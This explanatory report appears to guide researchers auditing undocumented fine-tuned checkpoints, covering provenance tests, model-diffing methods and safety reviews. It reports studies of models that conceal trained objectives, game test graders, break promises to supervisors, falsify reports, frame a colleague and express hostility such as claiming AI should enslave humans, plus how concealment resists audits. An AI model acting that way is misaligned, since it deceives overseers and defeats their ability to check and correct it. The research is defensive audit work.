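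If the checkpoint agrees with a candidate on 45% of prompts and with the best control on 40%, the five-point gap could easily be chance with 100 prompts. With 3,000 prompts, the same gap is almost four standard errors, which is enough to count as evidence.

Across more than 600 models with up to four billion parameters, the test found 80–90% of the real relationships, and 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct. Using more prompts helped it find weaker relationships but also produced more false matches, because it picked up similarities between models with no shared ancestry. Accuracy also depends on the controls. With only four random controls in the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the matches were correct. A medical model, for instance, needs other medical models as controls, or ordinary medical vocabulary may look like inheritance.

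In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present a method that returns a list of models, so it can identify more than one ancestor. In tests with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models. The method suits RLHF checkpoints, which may descend from both a base model and an SFT model, but it doesn't show which of the two was the immediate parent.

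Tests that compare outputs can make models with a similar style look as if they share weights. Ritch compared Spanner with PhyloLM, an earlier method that uses outputs. PhyloLM placed unrelated models from the same laboratory closer together (median distance 0.78) than those from different laboratories (1.16). Spanner gave both groups the same distance, 1.568. It also gave that distance to distilled models and their teachers, because a model can learn to imitate another's answers without inheriting any of its weights.

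Long further training can make a model's weights look unrelated to its parent's. For models whose developers had continued pretraining on large amounts of new text, the median Spanner distance was 1.44, close to the level for unrelated models, while PhyloLM still placed them near their parents at 0.43. If a checkpoint's outputs resemble a candidate's but its weights don't, the researcher has to consider both distillation and heavy retraining before ruling out that candidate.

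## Finding out what a checkpoint was trained to do

A researcher may know that an adapter was made for Qwen2.5-7B but not whether its developer rewarded correct programs, short answers or flattery. In 2025, Anthropic tested how well auditors could discover what a model was trained to do when its developers had deliberately hidden it.

### The auditing game

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how one group of researchers trained a version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to seek high scores from reward models even where people would want something else. They taught it about fictional reward-model biases, 52 in all, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. They then trained it to conceal its objective from anyone who asked. Building the model took months.

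Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the weights and samples of the training data all identified it. The fourth could only send prompts through an API, and failed. Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers, described teams spending "a few days" on audits like these, and *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that some auditors failed even after tens of researcher-hours. Neither figure shows how long the successful teams took.

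The concealment training covered only the model's replies as an assistant, so researchers had the model write the user's next message instead, and it sometimes revealed the objective. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret more easily. Some features linked to the hidden objective were active even during innocent requests.

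*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to the training data. The game can't separate the effect of the data from that of the weights, because the losing team had neither. A later experiment gives this explanation some support. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent played the same game with tools for chatting with the model, searching the data and inspecting the model's internals. It found the objective in 13% of runs, and in 42% when another program pooled the findings of many parallel runs. Both the data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the rates may be optimistic.

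The game's data was also unusually informative. As Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, the model learned about the biases from synthetic documents that described them, so an auditor who found one could read part of the answer. Ordinary preference pairs don't include such descriptions. An auditor who follows a card's link to hh-rlhf finds many chosen and rejected replies, but has to work out what separates them.

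Having the preference data helps an auditor a lot because it suggests specific predictions to test. If the chosen reply is the longer one in 70% of the pairs, for example, a reward model trained on them may well favour length. Without the data, the auditor has to get such predictions from the model itself. One approach is model diffing, which compares a fine-tuned model with the model it started from.

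### The Activation Difference Lens

As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on one narrow subject shifts these numbers even when the model is reading about something else. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), needs the weights of both models but none of the training data:

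1. Give both models the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text.
2. Record the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample, and subtract the starting model's from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Average the differences across all the samples, separately for each of the five positions. Whatever depended on a particular text should mostly cancel out.
4. Translate each average into tokens. A technique called Patchscope does this by inserting it into a short prompt built from repeated tokens and recording which tokens the model predicts next.
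5. Add a scaled-up copy of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 everyday requests. This is called steering.

One test model was trained on risky financial advice. Patchscope produced tokens such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When steered, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a sales pitch that began "Triple the risk to make returns?"

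Minder and colleagues tried the method on 33 fine-tuned models, derived from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six on bad advice, six to play a guessing game with a secret word, and one on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. An AI agent received the ADL results, could send a few prompts to both the original and fine-tuned models, and described what the training had been for. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject, and higher grades required specific details.

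| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The chat-only agent did well on the guessing-game models, which openly explained their game, and badly on most of the others.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict those documents slightly better by always making text about cakes more likely. To test this, they took the average difference between the fine-tuned and starting models' activations, and replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with the corresponding part from the starting model. The fine-tuned models then got worse at predicting their training documents. Two of the three tested also got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected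 if the traces are overfitting.

Varied training data should therefore weaken the traces, and it did. The researchers kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and mixed in ordinary text. One ordinary text for every ten documents was enough to reduce the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Part of the reduction came with poorer learning of the false facts, especially in Llama 3.2 1B. Broad chatbot-style training left little or no trace.

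This is discouraging for anyone with an RLHF checkpoint. General preference data covers many subjects, so the average may not reveal a single topic like "cakes".

### Diff Mining

Kocher and colleagues look for weaker signals in the models' outputs. At each point in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. Training can raise the logit of "cake" almost everywhere and still leave it too low for the model to write the word. Diff Mining finds such rises with these default settings:

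1. Take the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 ordinary web texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, subtract the starting model's logits from the checkpoint's.
3. List the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at that position.
4. Count how many of the 30,000 lists each token appears in, and keep the 100 most frequent.

Suppose a text begins "The council will meet on". The logit for "cake" rises from 1 in the starting model to 3 in the checkpoint, while the logit for "Monday" rises only from 14 to 14.1. Both models are very unlikely to write "cake" there, but if its logit rises by a similar amount in texts about football and tax, "cake" will end up near the top of the final list.

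In a real model with false beliefs about baking, including that bakers should use frozen butter, "Technique" appeared in 20.1% of the lists and "Frozen" in 9.6%. A guessing-game model had learned never to write its secret word, "smile", but its list included "selfies" and "photographs".

The method needs no access to a model's internals, but the two models must share a tokenizer. A variant groups tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on both baking and comments in Python code, this variant mostly separated cookery words from programming words. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, because the training documents had capitalised headings.

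Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on models whose training included up to two ordinary texts per synthetic document. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every mixing ratio, and the agent that received them wrote better descriptions. The comparison covered only one subject, baking, and one base model with 1.7 billion weights. It also used a version of ADL that replaces Patchscope with a simpler technique for translating the averages, and Minder and colleagues had already found this version weaker. Diff Mining probably works better than ADL on diluted data, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

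### Contrastive Decoding Diffing

A list of tokens leaves a lot to interpretation. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, instead try to make the checkpoint write out what it learned. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), uses both models' output probabilities:

1. Leave out the chat format, so that the model continues a text instead of answering a user.
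2. Start with nothing at all, or with "The", "In", "A" or "It".
3. Choose each new token by a score that exaggerates the difference between the models: (1 + *w*) × log(checkpoint's probability) − *w* × log(starting model's probability). The weight *w* is normally 1. Ignore any token less than a tenth as likely as the checkpoint's most likely one.
4. Generate ten texts from each opening, and have another language model summarise all 50.

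Brzozowski and colleagues write the weight as β, but it has no connection with the β of the KL penalty.

Suppose that after "The", the checkpoint gives "city" a probability of 0.20 and "cake" 0.10, while the starting model gives them 0.20 and 0.01. With *w* at 1, the score weights each token in proportion to the checkpoint's probability squared, then divided by the starting model's probability. This gives 0.2 for "city" and 1 for "cake", so "cake" goes from half as likely as "city" to five times as likely. Once the text is about cake, the same calculation at each later token brings out the details.

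The main test used 20 models, made by training four base models on each of five sets of false facts. The grading was stricter than before. A 4 required at least two specific facts, such as a number or a name, and a 5 required five. CDD averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models. ADL averaged 2.42 overall, and it usually found the subject but few of the facts. Brzozowski and colleagues count 19 wins for CDD, but their table shows a tie on one of these, a model trained on false facts about Roman concrete. The agent in this test could not question the models, whereas Minder and colleagues' agent could.

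CDD is much faster than ADL, taking an average of 17 seconds on models with one to two billion weights, compared with 48 minutes. Three of CDD's four weaker results were on the largest model, which has 32 billion weights. Doubling *w* and dropping the cut-off for unlikely tokens raised that model's average score from 3.49 to 4.36. Someone with an undocumented checkpoint couldn't tune the settings this way, because they would have no known answer to grade against.

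The recovered text can also mislead readers about what a developer wanted. An invented expert called Dr Elena Rodriguez appeared in the output for all five subjects, in roles including baking researcher, drug regulator and specialist in ancient building materials. The language model that wrote the training documents had kept reusing her. She was in 56% of the documents on drug approval, but the developers did not intend to teach the models about her. How often something appears in the recovered text is also not a reliable guide to how often it appeared in the training documents. She was in 49% of the texts that CDD produced from the baking models, but only 0.5% of the baking documents.

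Brzozowski and colleagues also tested ten models trained on existing reasoning datasets. CDD recovered the dataset's subject each time, along with details such as the layout of the questions, while ADL mostly failed. CDD was worse at identifying how the models had learned to answer. It distinguished training with written-out reasoning from training without it for only two of the five pairs of models. This weakness matters because RLHF often changes the manner of an answer more than its subject.

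### From test models to RLHF checkpoints

Most of these models were trained to imitate text on a narrow subject, so there is little direct evidence about checkpoints produced by preference training or reinforcement learning.

| Method | Main test models | Closest case to an RLHF checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| ADL | 33 models trained on example text | Chatbot-style training, with little or no trace |
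| Diff Mining | Models trained on synthetic documents, some with ordinary text mixed in | A copy of the auditing-game model, trained partly with DPO |
| CDD | 20 models trained on synthetic documents and 10 on reasoning datasets | None |

None of the three groups reports recovering a known reward from a PPO checkpoint. Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a Llama model that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1, whose developers used reinforcement learning. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". But the Llama model learned this style by imitating R1, and the tokens don't show what R1's developers rewarded.

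The DPO case looks more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues' public copy of the auditing-game model is based on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on the documents about biases, then used DPO twice, first to make it act on the biases and then to make it hide that it did. Traces of the biases remained in the logits after this concealment training. On ordinary web text, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic". The most frequent, "AI", appeared in about 60% of the lists.

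DPO probably didn't put them there, though. One of the biases is that reward models score Spanish answers higher when they contain a colour word. Sheshadri and colleagues removed examples of this bias from the DPO data to test whether the model would still apply it. When Kocher and colleagues switched to multilingual text, colour words rose to the top of the list. The model must have learned the connection between Spanish and colours from the documents, although DPO may have strengthened it. Running Diff Mining separately on the copies saved before and after DPO would show how much each stage contributed. Until someone does that, the result is weak evidence that the method works on a checkpoint that had only preference training.

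All three methods also depend on having the right starting model. Minder and colleagues tested one wrong choice by comparing their fine-tuned chatbots with the original base models, so the differences also included all the chatbot training. Their agent did about as well as before. But the signal from 40,000 documents about one set of false facts is strong enough to stand out from chatbot training. A short PPO run may produce a much weaker signal, and the effects of SFT could easily hide it if the comparison uses the base model.

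If a checkpoint is released as an adapter, a researcher who has the correct base can easily compare the model with and without that training by turning the adapter off. The researcher can't do this if the owner merged an earlier training stage into the base and did not upload the result.

### Topics and incentives

The model had learned that reward models favor chocolate in recipes and penalize a particular feature of Kotlin code. Kocher and colleagues could match tokens such as "chocolate", "Kotlin", "atomic" and "decimal" to biases because they had the list of biases. An auditor who knew nothing about the auditing game might reasonably guess from the same tokens that someone had trained the model on recipes, programming and chemistry. The auditor would have the subjects but not the rule for each one, and would still have to guess that a single aim connected them.

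Describing an incentive means saying which answer the training favoured over which alternative, but the same tokens are often consistent with opposite incentives. In the hacker-test adapter, for example, an increase in words about software tests could come from a reward for cheating or from a reward for warning users about cheating.

Researchers can tell such explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. Sheshadri and colleagues used this method to test whether their model aimed to please reward models or had only learned a set of habits. They gave it several news articles, one of which reported a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. Some versions attributed the preference to reward models, and others to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. They then asked the model about an unrelated article and checked whether its answer followed the preference.

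A model whose objective is to satisfy reward models should follow their preferences more than a reviewer's. In a Claude Haiku version of the model, the gap between the two grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the public copy, it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The public copy did apply biases absent from its DPO data, which suggests it learned something more general than memorised habits. The evidence about its objective is therefore mixed, even though its makers chose the training data and published all of it.

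An auditor can use the same approach on an ordinary checkpoint. If Diff Mining suggests that apologies have become more common, the auditor can write pairs of answers that differ only in whether they contain an apology. If the checkpoint favours the apology more than the starting model does across many such pairs, including pairs where an apology makes no sense, that is good evidence that training encouraged apologies, though not that the owner wanted them.

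### Asking the model

Asking the checkpoint what its training rewarded is much simpler, and sometimes it works. Before concealment training, the public copy told a curious user that its odd habits came from biases in reward models. Afterwards, it almost never did, even when the user already knew the biases. Making the model write the user's next message also stopped working. In the original game, this had produced useful information in 1.2% of samples.

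Few people who upload a test checkpoint are likely to have trained it to conceal what it was trained to do. A bigger problem is that the checkpoint may have no information about its training to report. The public copy was trained on documents that described its biases, but PPO gives a model only scores, without explaining them. An RLHF checkpoint that describes its own reward fluently may be repeating general information about RLHF from its base model's training data.

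Watching what a model does is more reliable than asking it about itself. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, all trained not to confess. An AI agent that could only chat with a model got ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and one of them was right in 35.5% of runs. The agent did best on behaviours that showed up in ordinary answers, such as flattery.

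The most effective tools had another language model write many varied prompts. Some gave the target the opening words of its answer, and others gave it plain text to continue. With plain text, the agent's success rate rose to 58.0%. The same techniques without the varied prompts made no difference, so the gain seems to have come from the variety. Tools that read or changed the models' internals helped less, and one meant to steer models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%.

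AuditBench also reports that when a tool produced a useful clue, the agent often ignored it, lost it among irrelevant results or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. Scores for how many "relevant" tokens a method finds may therefore overstate how much it would help an auditor.

Results depended heavily on the type of training. The agent with the plain-text tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents about their behaviour and then had SFT to stop them confessing. It gained much less on models that had learned from example conversations. Where the concealment training had used KTO, a method that learns from answers labelled good or bad, most of that gain disappeared. RLHF checkpoints also learn from answers to prompts, so the results for conversation-trained models are probably the better guide.

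Audits can work well when a model isn't hiding anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test of Anthropic's own auditing procedure on five models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic openly, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Many RLHF effects are subtler than sabotage, and an ordinary user might see a slight preference for long or agreeable answers as normal chatbot style.

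### An order of work

This order starts with the records and leaves the slowest comparison until late. It is for a researcher who has already identified the starting model or has a short list of candidates.

1. Look for the training data through the card, the dataset tags and any linked log. Read a sample of the preference pairs and count simple differences between chosen and rejected replies, such as length, refusals and praise for the user. Stop when there are two or three predictions specific enough to be wrong.
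2. Send the same varied prompts to the checkpoint and its starting model, then ask the checkpoint directly about its training. Fifty prompts are enough for a first pass, though they will usually miss rare behaviour. Stop when new prompts no longer suggest new differences. Treat anything the model tells you about its reward as a lead to check.
3. Run Diff Mining on web text with the default settings, and again on text like the checkpoint's likely training prompts. If possible, do the same for an unrelated fine-tune of the same starting model, because tokens that rise in both are probably not specific to this one. Stop if only punctuation and common words remain.
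4. If the tokens point to a narrow subject, use CDD to look for specific facts or phrases. Run it once at the default settings and, for a large model, once more with *w* at 2. Stop if the 50 texts have nothing in common. Trying further settings until something striking appears is a good way to find a coincidence.
5. Use ADL if the other methods disagree or if there is a strong reason to suspect narrow training. Stop after one run with steering. Since broad chatbot training leaves almost no trace, an empty result doesn't mean that the checkpoint is unchanged.
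6. Turn the best remaining explanation into pairs of prompts or answers that differ in one respect, and test them on both models. Use new examples, not the ones that suggested the explanation. Stop when the surviving explanations predict the same answers.

A researcher can record the behaviour that changed, list the rewards that would explain it and ask the checkpoint's owner which one was used.

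## Reaching a safety judgement when the record is incomplete

If the owner doesn't reply, someone may still have to decide whether the checkpoint is safe for its intended use. A model that sometimes invents details does little harm when one researcher uses it to summarise Reddit posts, but it could hurt a patient if a clinic used it on medical records. The reviewer should therefore write down the intended use first and then try to answer five questions about the checkpoint.

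| Question | What a card would give | Substitute without a card | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| What behaviour did training reward? | Reward model or rule, preference data, β | Differences from the starting model, checked with matched prompts | Several rewards can explain the same behaviour |
| Did someone put a flaw in on purpose? | The purpose of the run, the flaw and anything that triggers it | The owner's papers and other repositories, and tests for known kinds of flaw | A flaw with an unknown trigger may never appear |
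| Which stage of training is this? | Step number, planned length, earlier and later stages | Upload messages and comparison with other saves | The last upload may not be the last save |
| What did the developer test? | Prompts, number of answers, judge, failures | The reviewer's own tests of the checkpoint and its starting model | The results cover only the kinds of prompt tried |
| Who may use it? | Licence, intended users, prohibited uses | The base model's licence and use policy | The owner may know of limits that nobody else does, such as terms on the training data |

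The base model's terms can also be hard to find. Chae and colleagues found an explicit licence for 425 of the 500 most downloaded models, but a use policy for only 106. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the models' cards and licences don't mention it. Chae and colleagues also argue that a separate list of prohibited uses is legally incompatible with permissive licences such as Apache 2.0. Even when the terms permit using a checkpoint, they aren't evidence of how it behaves.

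### Why the base model's safety results do not carry over

When a card has no test results, relying on those of the starting model is risky, as Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets: two of general instructions, one of programming instructions, one of school maths problems (GSM8K) and one of medical exam questions. Most runs used LoRA and only 1,600 examples. They then sent 288 harmful requests to each of the 138 resulting models and used another language model to judge whether the model had complied.

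Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 cases, although the training data was harmless. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, normally refuses to explain how to rob a bank. It began to write a plan after 200 training steps on Alpaca, one of the general instruction datasets, but still refused after 200 steps on GSM8K.

The type of data was a useful but unreliable clue to how much fine-tuning weakened refusals. Alpaca weakened them in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, while the maths and medical data usually had little effect. But GSM8K, a maths dataset, raised compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Runs that differed only in their seed had compliance rates that differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. On the three instruction datasets, Llama-3.1-8B complied with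 54–84% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning, compared with 34–59% after LoRA.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that kept refusing in Cao and colleagues' experiments. The training settings or safety tests presumably differed enough to change the result. So a reviewer could not predict the effect on safety from a card that named only the base model, dataset and method.

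The fine-tuned models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the original models' activations. At the last token of a request, the same probes were at least 97.7% accurate in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A reviewer who checked only whether a checkpoint distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones would have passed all 138 checkpoints.

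The starting model needs the same test, because some chat models comply fairly often before any fine-tuning. Ministral-8B complied with 24.3% of the requests at that stage, so a rate of 25% in one of its descendants would not show that later training had done damage. The same rate would show damage in a descendant of Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 0.7%.

All these runs used supervised fine-tuning, and RLHF could either increase or reduce refusals. A reward that favours careful refusals might make a checkpoint safer than its starting model, while a reward for answering everything could make it less safe. Some experiments start from a model with no safety training, such as the Pythia models that Huang and colleagues used, so there are no safety results to carry over.

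### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Refusal tests can miss another kind of damage. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. In some of these answers, it claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

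These models generally continued to refuse openly harmful requests. Models that the researchers had trained to comply with such requests did so without showing the same broad hostility. A reviewer therefore needs to test for both compliance with harmful requests and broad hostility.

It is unclear how often small open models would have this problem. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained each model on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, using two seeds. Only two models became significantly more misaligned than their controls with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others did with one seed.

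A one-billion-weight checkpoint could still have the problem, although that finding is reassuring. Betley and colleagues cite follow-up work that used bad medical, financial and sports advice instead of code. It found the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights, and the highest rate was 40%.

The reported rate also depends on the questions and the judge. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the 20% rate for GPT-4o came from eight questions that the original researchers had picked afterwards, and that the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance was 6%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the same answers can get substantially different scores when the judge or the threshold changes. If a model card gave only "misalignment: 6%", a reviewer could not compare that figure with any other rate.

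Reinforcement learning can cause emergent misalignment too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models trained with a grader that rewarded wrong answers became misaligned in many other areas. The effect was stronger in models without safety training. According to *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), whether safety training helps or hurts depends on the design of the training environment.

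The closest experiment to an ordinary Hub upload is in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They built their training program on TRL, the library behind several of the automatic cards described earlier. They rewarded models mainly for passing programming tests, but left three ways to cheat. In one version, the models were first given synthetic documents about the cheats. Both sizes of Olmo, an open model from Ai2, learned to cheat, but neither size of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, did.

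One of the cheating models, Olmo-7B, framed a colleague in 65% of the runs of a test designed to tempt it. In a second training run with a different seed, the rate was 39%. A control run with the cheats disabled also became slightly more misaligned, which makes the overall effect in Olmo-7B less certain, but the rise on this test was significant. Across all the experiments, the models often cheated but did not consistently become broadly misaligned. A reviewer who read about the loophole in a model card would therefore know to check for misalignment, but not whether the model was misaligned.

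β had an unexpected effect in some of these runs. In the larger Olmo model, a higher KL penalty went with more cases where the model cheated without mentioning the cheat in its written reasoning. A reviewer who reads that reasoning and finds nothing wrong has only weak evidence that the model is honest, especially if β is unknown.

### Why the stage of training matters

Two checkpoints from one run can behave very differently. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They examined how much each checkpoint's behaviour depended on its beliefs about what the grader rewarded, a tendency they call reward-seeking.

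A model that follows its grader acts the same as one that follows its developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell the two kinds of model apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on synthetic documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

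| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late. Before these honesty tests, the researchers had tested all four checkpoints on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 programming tests, rose during training, while its preferences between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less. The rise was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

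This evidence comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the method assumes that the extra documents changed only the intended beliefs. It is still a good enough reason not to apply one checkpoint's result to another. It also makes a passing result harder to interpret, since a late checkpoint may keep its promises in a test because it believes the grader rewards honesty, and may stop when it believes otherwise.

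Reviewers can't assume that a checkpoint from any particular stage of training is safe. Cao and colleagues found that, in the runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after 25 of 200 steps. Emergent misalignment tends to come later. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40 and was not yet measurably misaligned, which is why they recommend stopping early. Betley and colleagues doubt that this would work, because their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was still getting better at the task after misalignment had begun to grow. Behaviour can also reverse. In one of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the model learned to cheat and later stopped.

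If a repository's commit message is "Training in progress, step 500", the reviewer should test that exact revision, and test again if the owner uploads another. If several checkpoints are available, the reviewer can run a short version of the test on each to find out whether the behaviour is still changing.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose a reviewer sends 300 independent prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer.

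An upper limit of 1% on the failure rate does not rule out serious faults. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 10,000 has a 97% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰) of passing all 300 prompts. A service that handled a million similar prompts would produce about 100 failures.

| True failure rate | Chance that 50 prompts miss it | Chance that 300 prompts miss it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
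| 6% | 5% | Almost zero | 49 |
| 1% | 61% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 74% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 97% | 29,956 |

The first row resembles a real case. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, the public Qwen-Coder model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code gives misaligned answers only 6% of the time. In a forum comment, Samyani described asking this model the eight standard questions and getting no misaligned answers, though a later attempt did elicit misalignment. At a rate of 6% per answer, asking eight questions once each would produce no misaligned answers about 61% of the time.

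The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble what users will ask. A hundred answers to each of three questions are not 300 independent prompts, because a model may often fail on one question and never on another. The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half, the upper limit after 300 clean results is about 2% instead of 1%. Cao and colleagues' two judges agreed on 98.7% of answers when assessing whether a model had complied with a request. Schreiber and Goldstein's two judges had the broader task of scoring alignment and agreed only moderately.

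Knowing how the developer trained the model can save a reviewer far more work than having a better judge. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings, which resembled the training data.

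If 0.4% of answers are misaligned, a reviewer would need about 750 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With the Python format, 12 prompts would be enough. The reviewer would have a good reason to try that format if the model card disclosed that one fifth of the training examples are insecure code.

A topic can also trigger misaligned replies. The same researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned replies to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its replies were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

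Later training can make misalignment rarer without removing it. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python format, it still gave them 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it. A model card that described only the chat training would omit the insecure-code training, which a tester most needs to know about.

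Without a model card, the reviewer has to guess which cues might trigger a fault. Model diffing may suggest a subject, and the repository's name may suggest a task. It makes sense to use part of the 300 prompts to test those guesses and common formats such as code and JSON, and to report the results separately, because a pooled failure rate would hide a fault that appears in only one format.

### How much a missing card matters

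Most test checkpoints pose little practical risk because few people download them and many are too weak for anyone to want to use them for serious work. Even a well-known flawed model, the insecure-code model published by the *Emergent Misalignment* account, appears from its Hub page to have had only 563 downloads about two months after release.

Even an honest card can also mislead. Betley and colleagues trained control models on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, such as teaching a class. They found no broad misalignment, and a card would have reported that. When Dubiński and colleagues later retested GPT-4.1 models trained this way, 7.1% of the answers to prompts that mentioned preparing class materials were misaligned.

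A reviewer can also make the opposite error and overestimate the risk. EleutherAI, a research group, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on the insecure code, and the resulting checkpoint's card reports no misaligned answers to the original questions, "for reasons we don't currently understand". A reviewer who judged that checkpoint by its training data alone would probably have called it misaligned.

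Cards can also go out of date. wiwu2390 uploaded the current adapter for *qwen-coder-insecure-test* about a month after the README. Developers also have a reason to leave out unflattering results, as Chae and colleagues acknowledge. A reviewer therefore has to test the model whether or not it has a card.

Missing cards matter most because some models on the Hub were given flaws on purpose. Such a model, called a model organism, looks like any other set of weights, and its flaw may rarely appear in normal use. Some owners label these models clearly. For example, the card for cds-jb's *em-bad_medical-broad* describes the model as "deliberately misaligned" and warns readers not to deploy it.

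The card for the original insecure-code model, *Qwen Coder Insecure*, is less direct. In three sentences, it names the paper, base model and dataset, and warns that the model is "not suited for production workloads". It doesn't state that the model is misaligned, although the paper's title strongly hints at it. A copy under another Hugging Face account kept the notice, but others who copy or merge the weights may drop it.

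There seems to be no documented case of someone merging an unlabelled model organism into an ordinary model, or citing one as an ordinary model in a paper. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because anyone who did this would not know there was anything to report.

The closest case involves Featherless, a company that hosts open models. Featherless' *Qwen-Coder-Insecure-e15* (2026) describes a model by itea1001 as "designed for code-related tasks" and praises its "robust performance". The model's name and base model match those of the insecure-code organism, but the description doesn't identify the training data, so it may be a different kind of model. Featherless' *Qwen-Coder-Insecure* (2025), the page for the original organism, describes it as a model for research into misalignment and not for production. The most likely reason for the difference is that the original model's card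 included a warning that Featherless could repeat. Neither page shows that anyone has used its model in a product.

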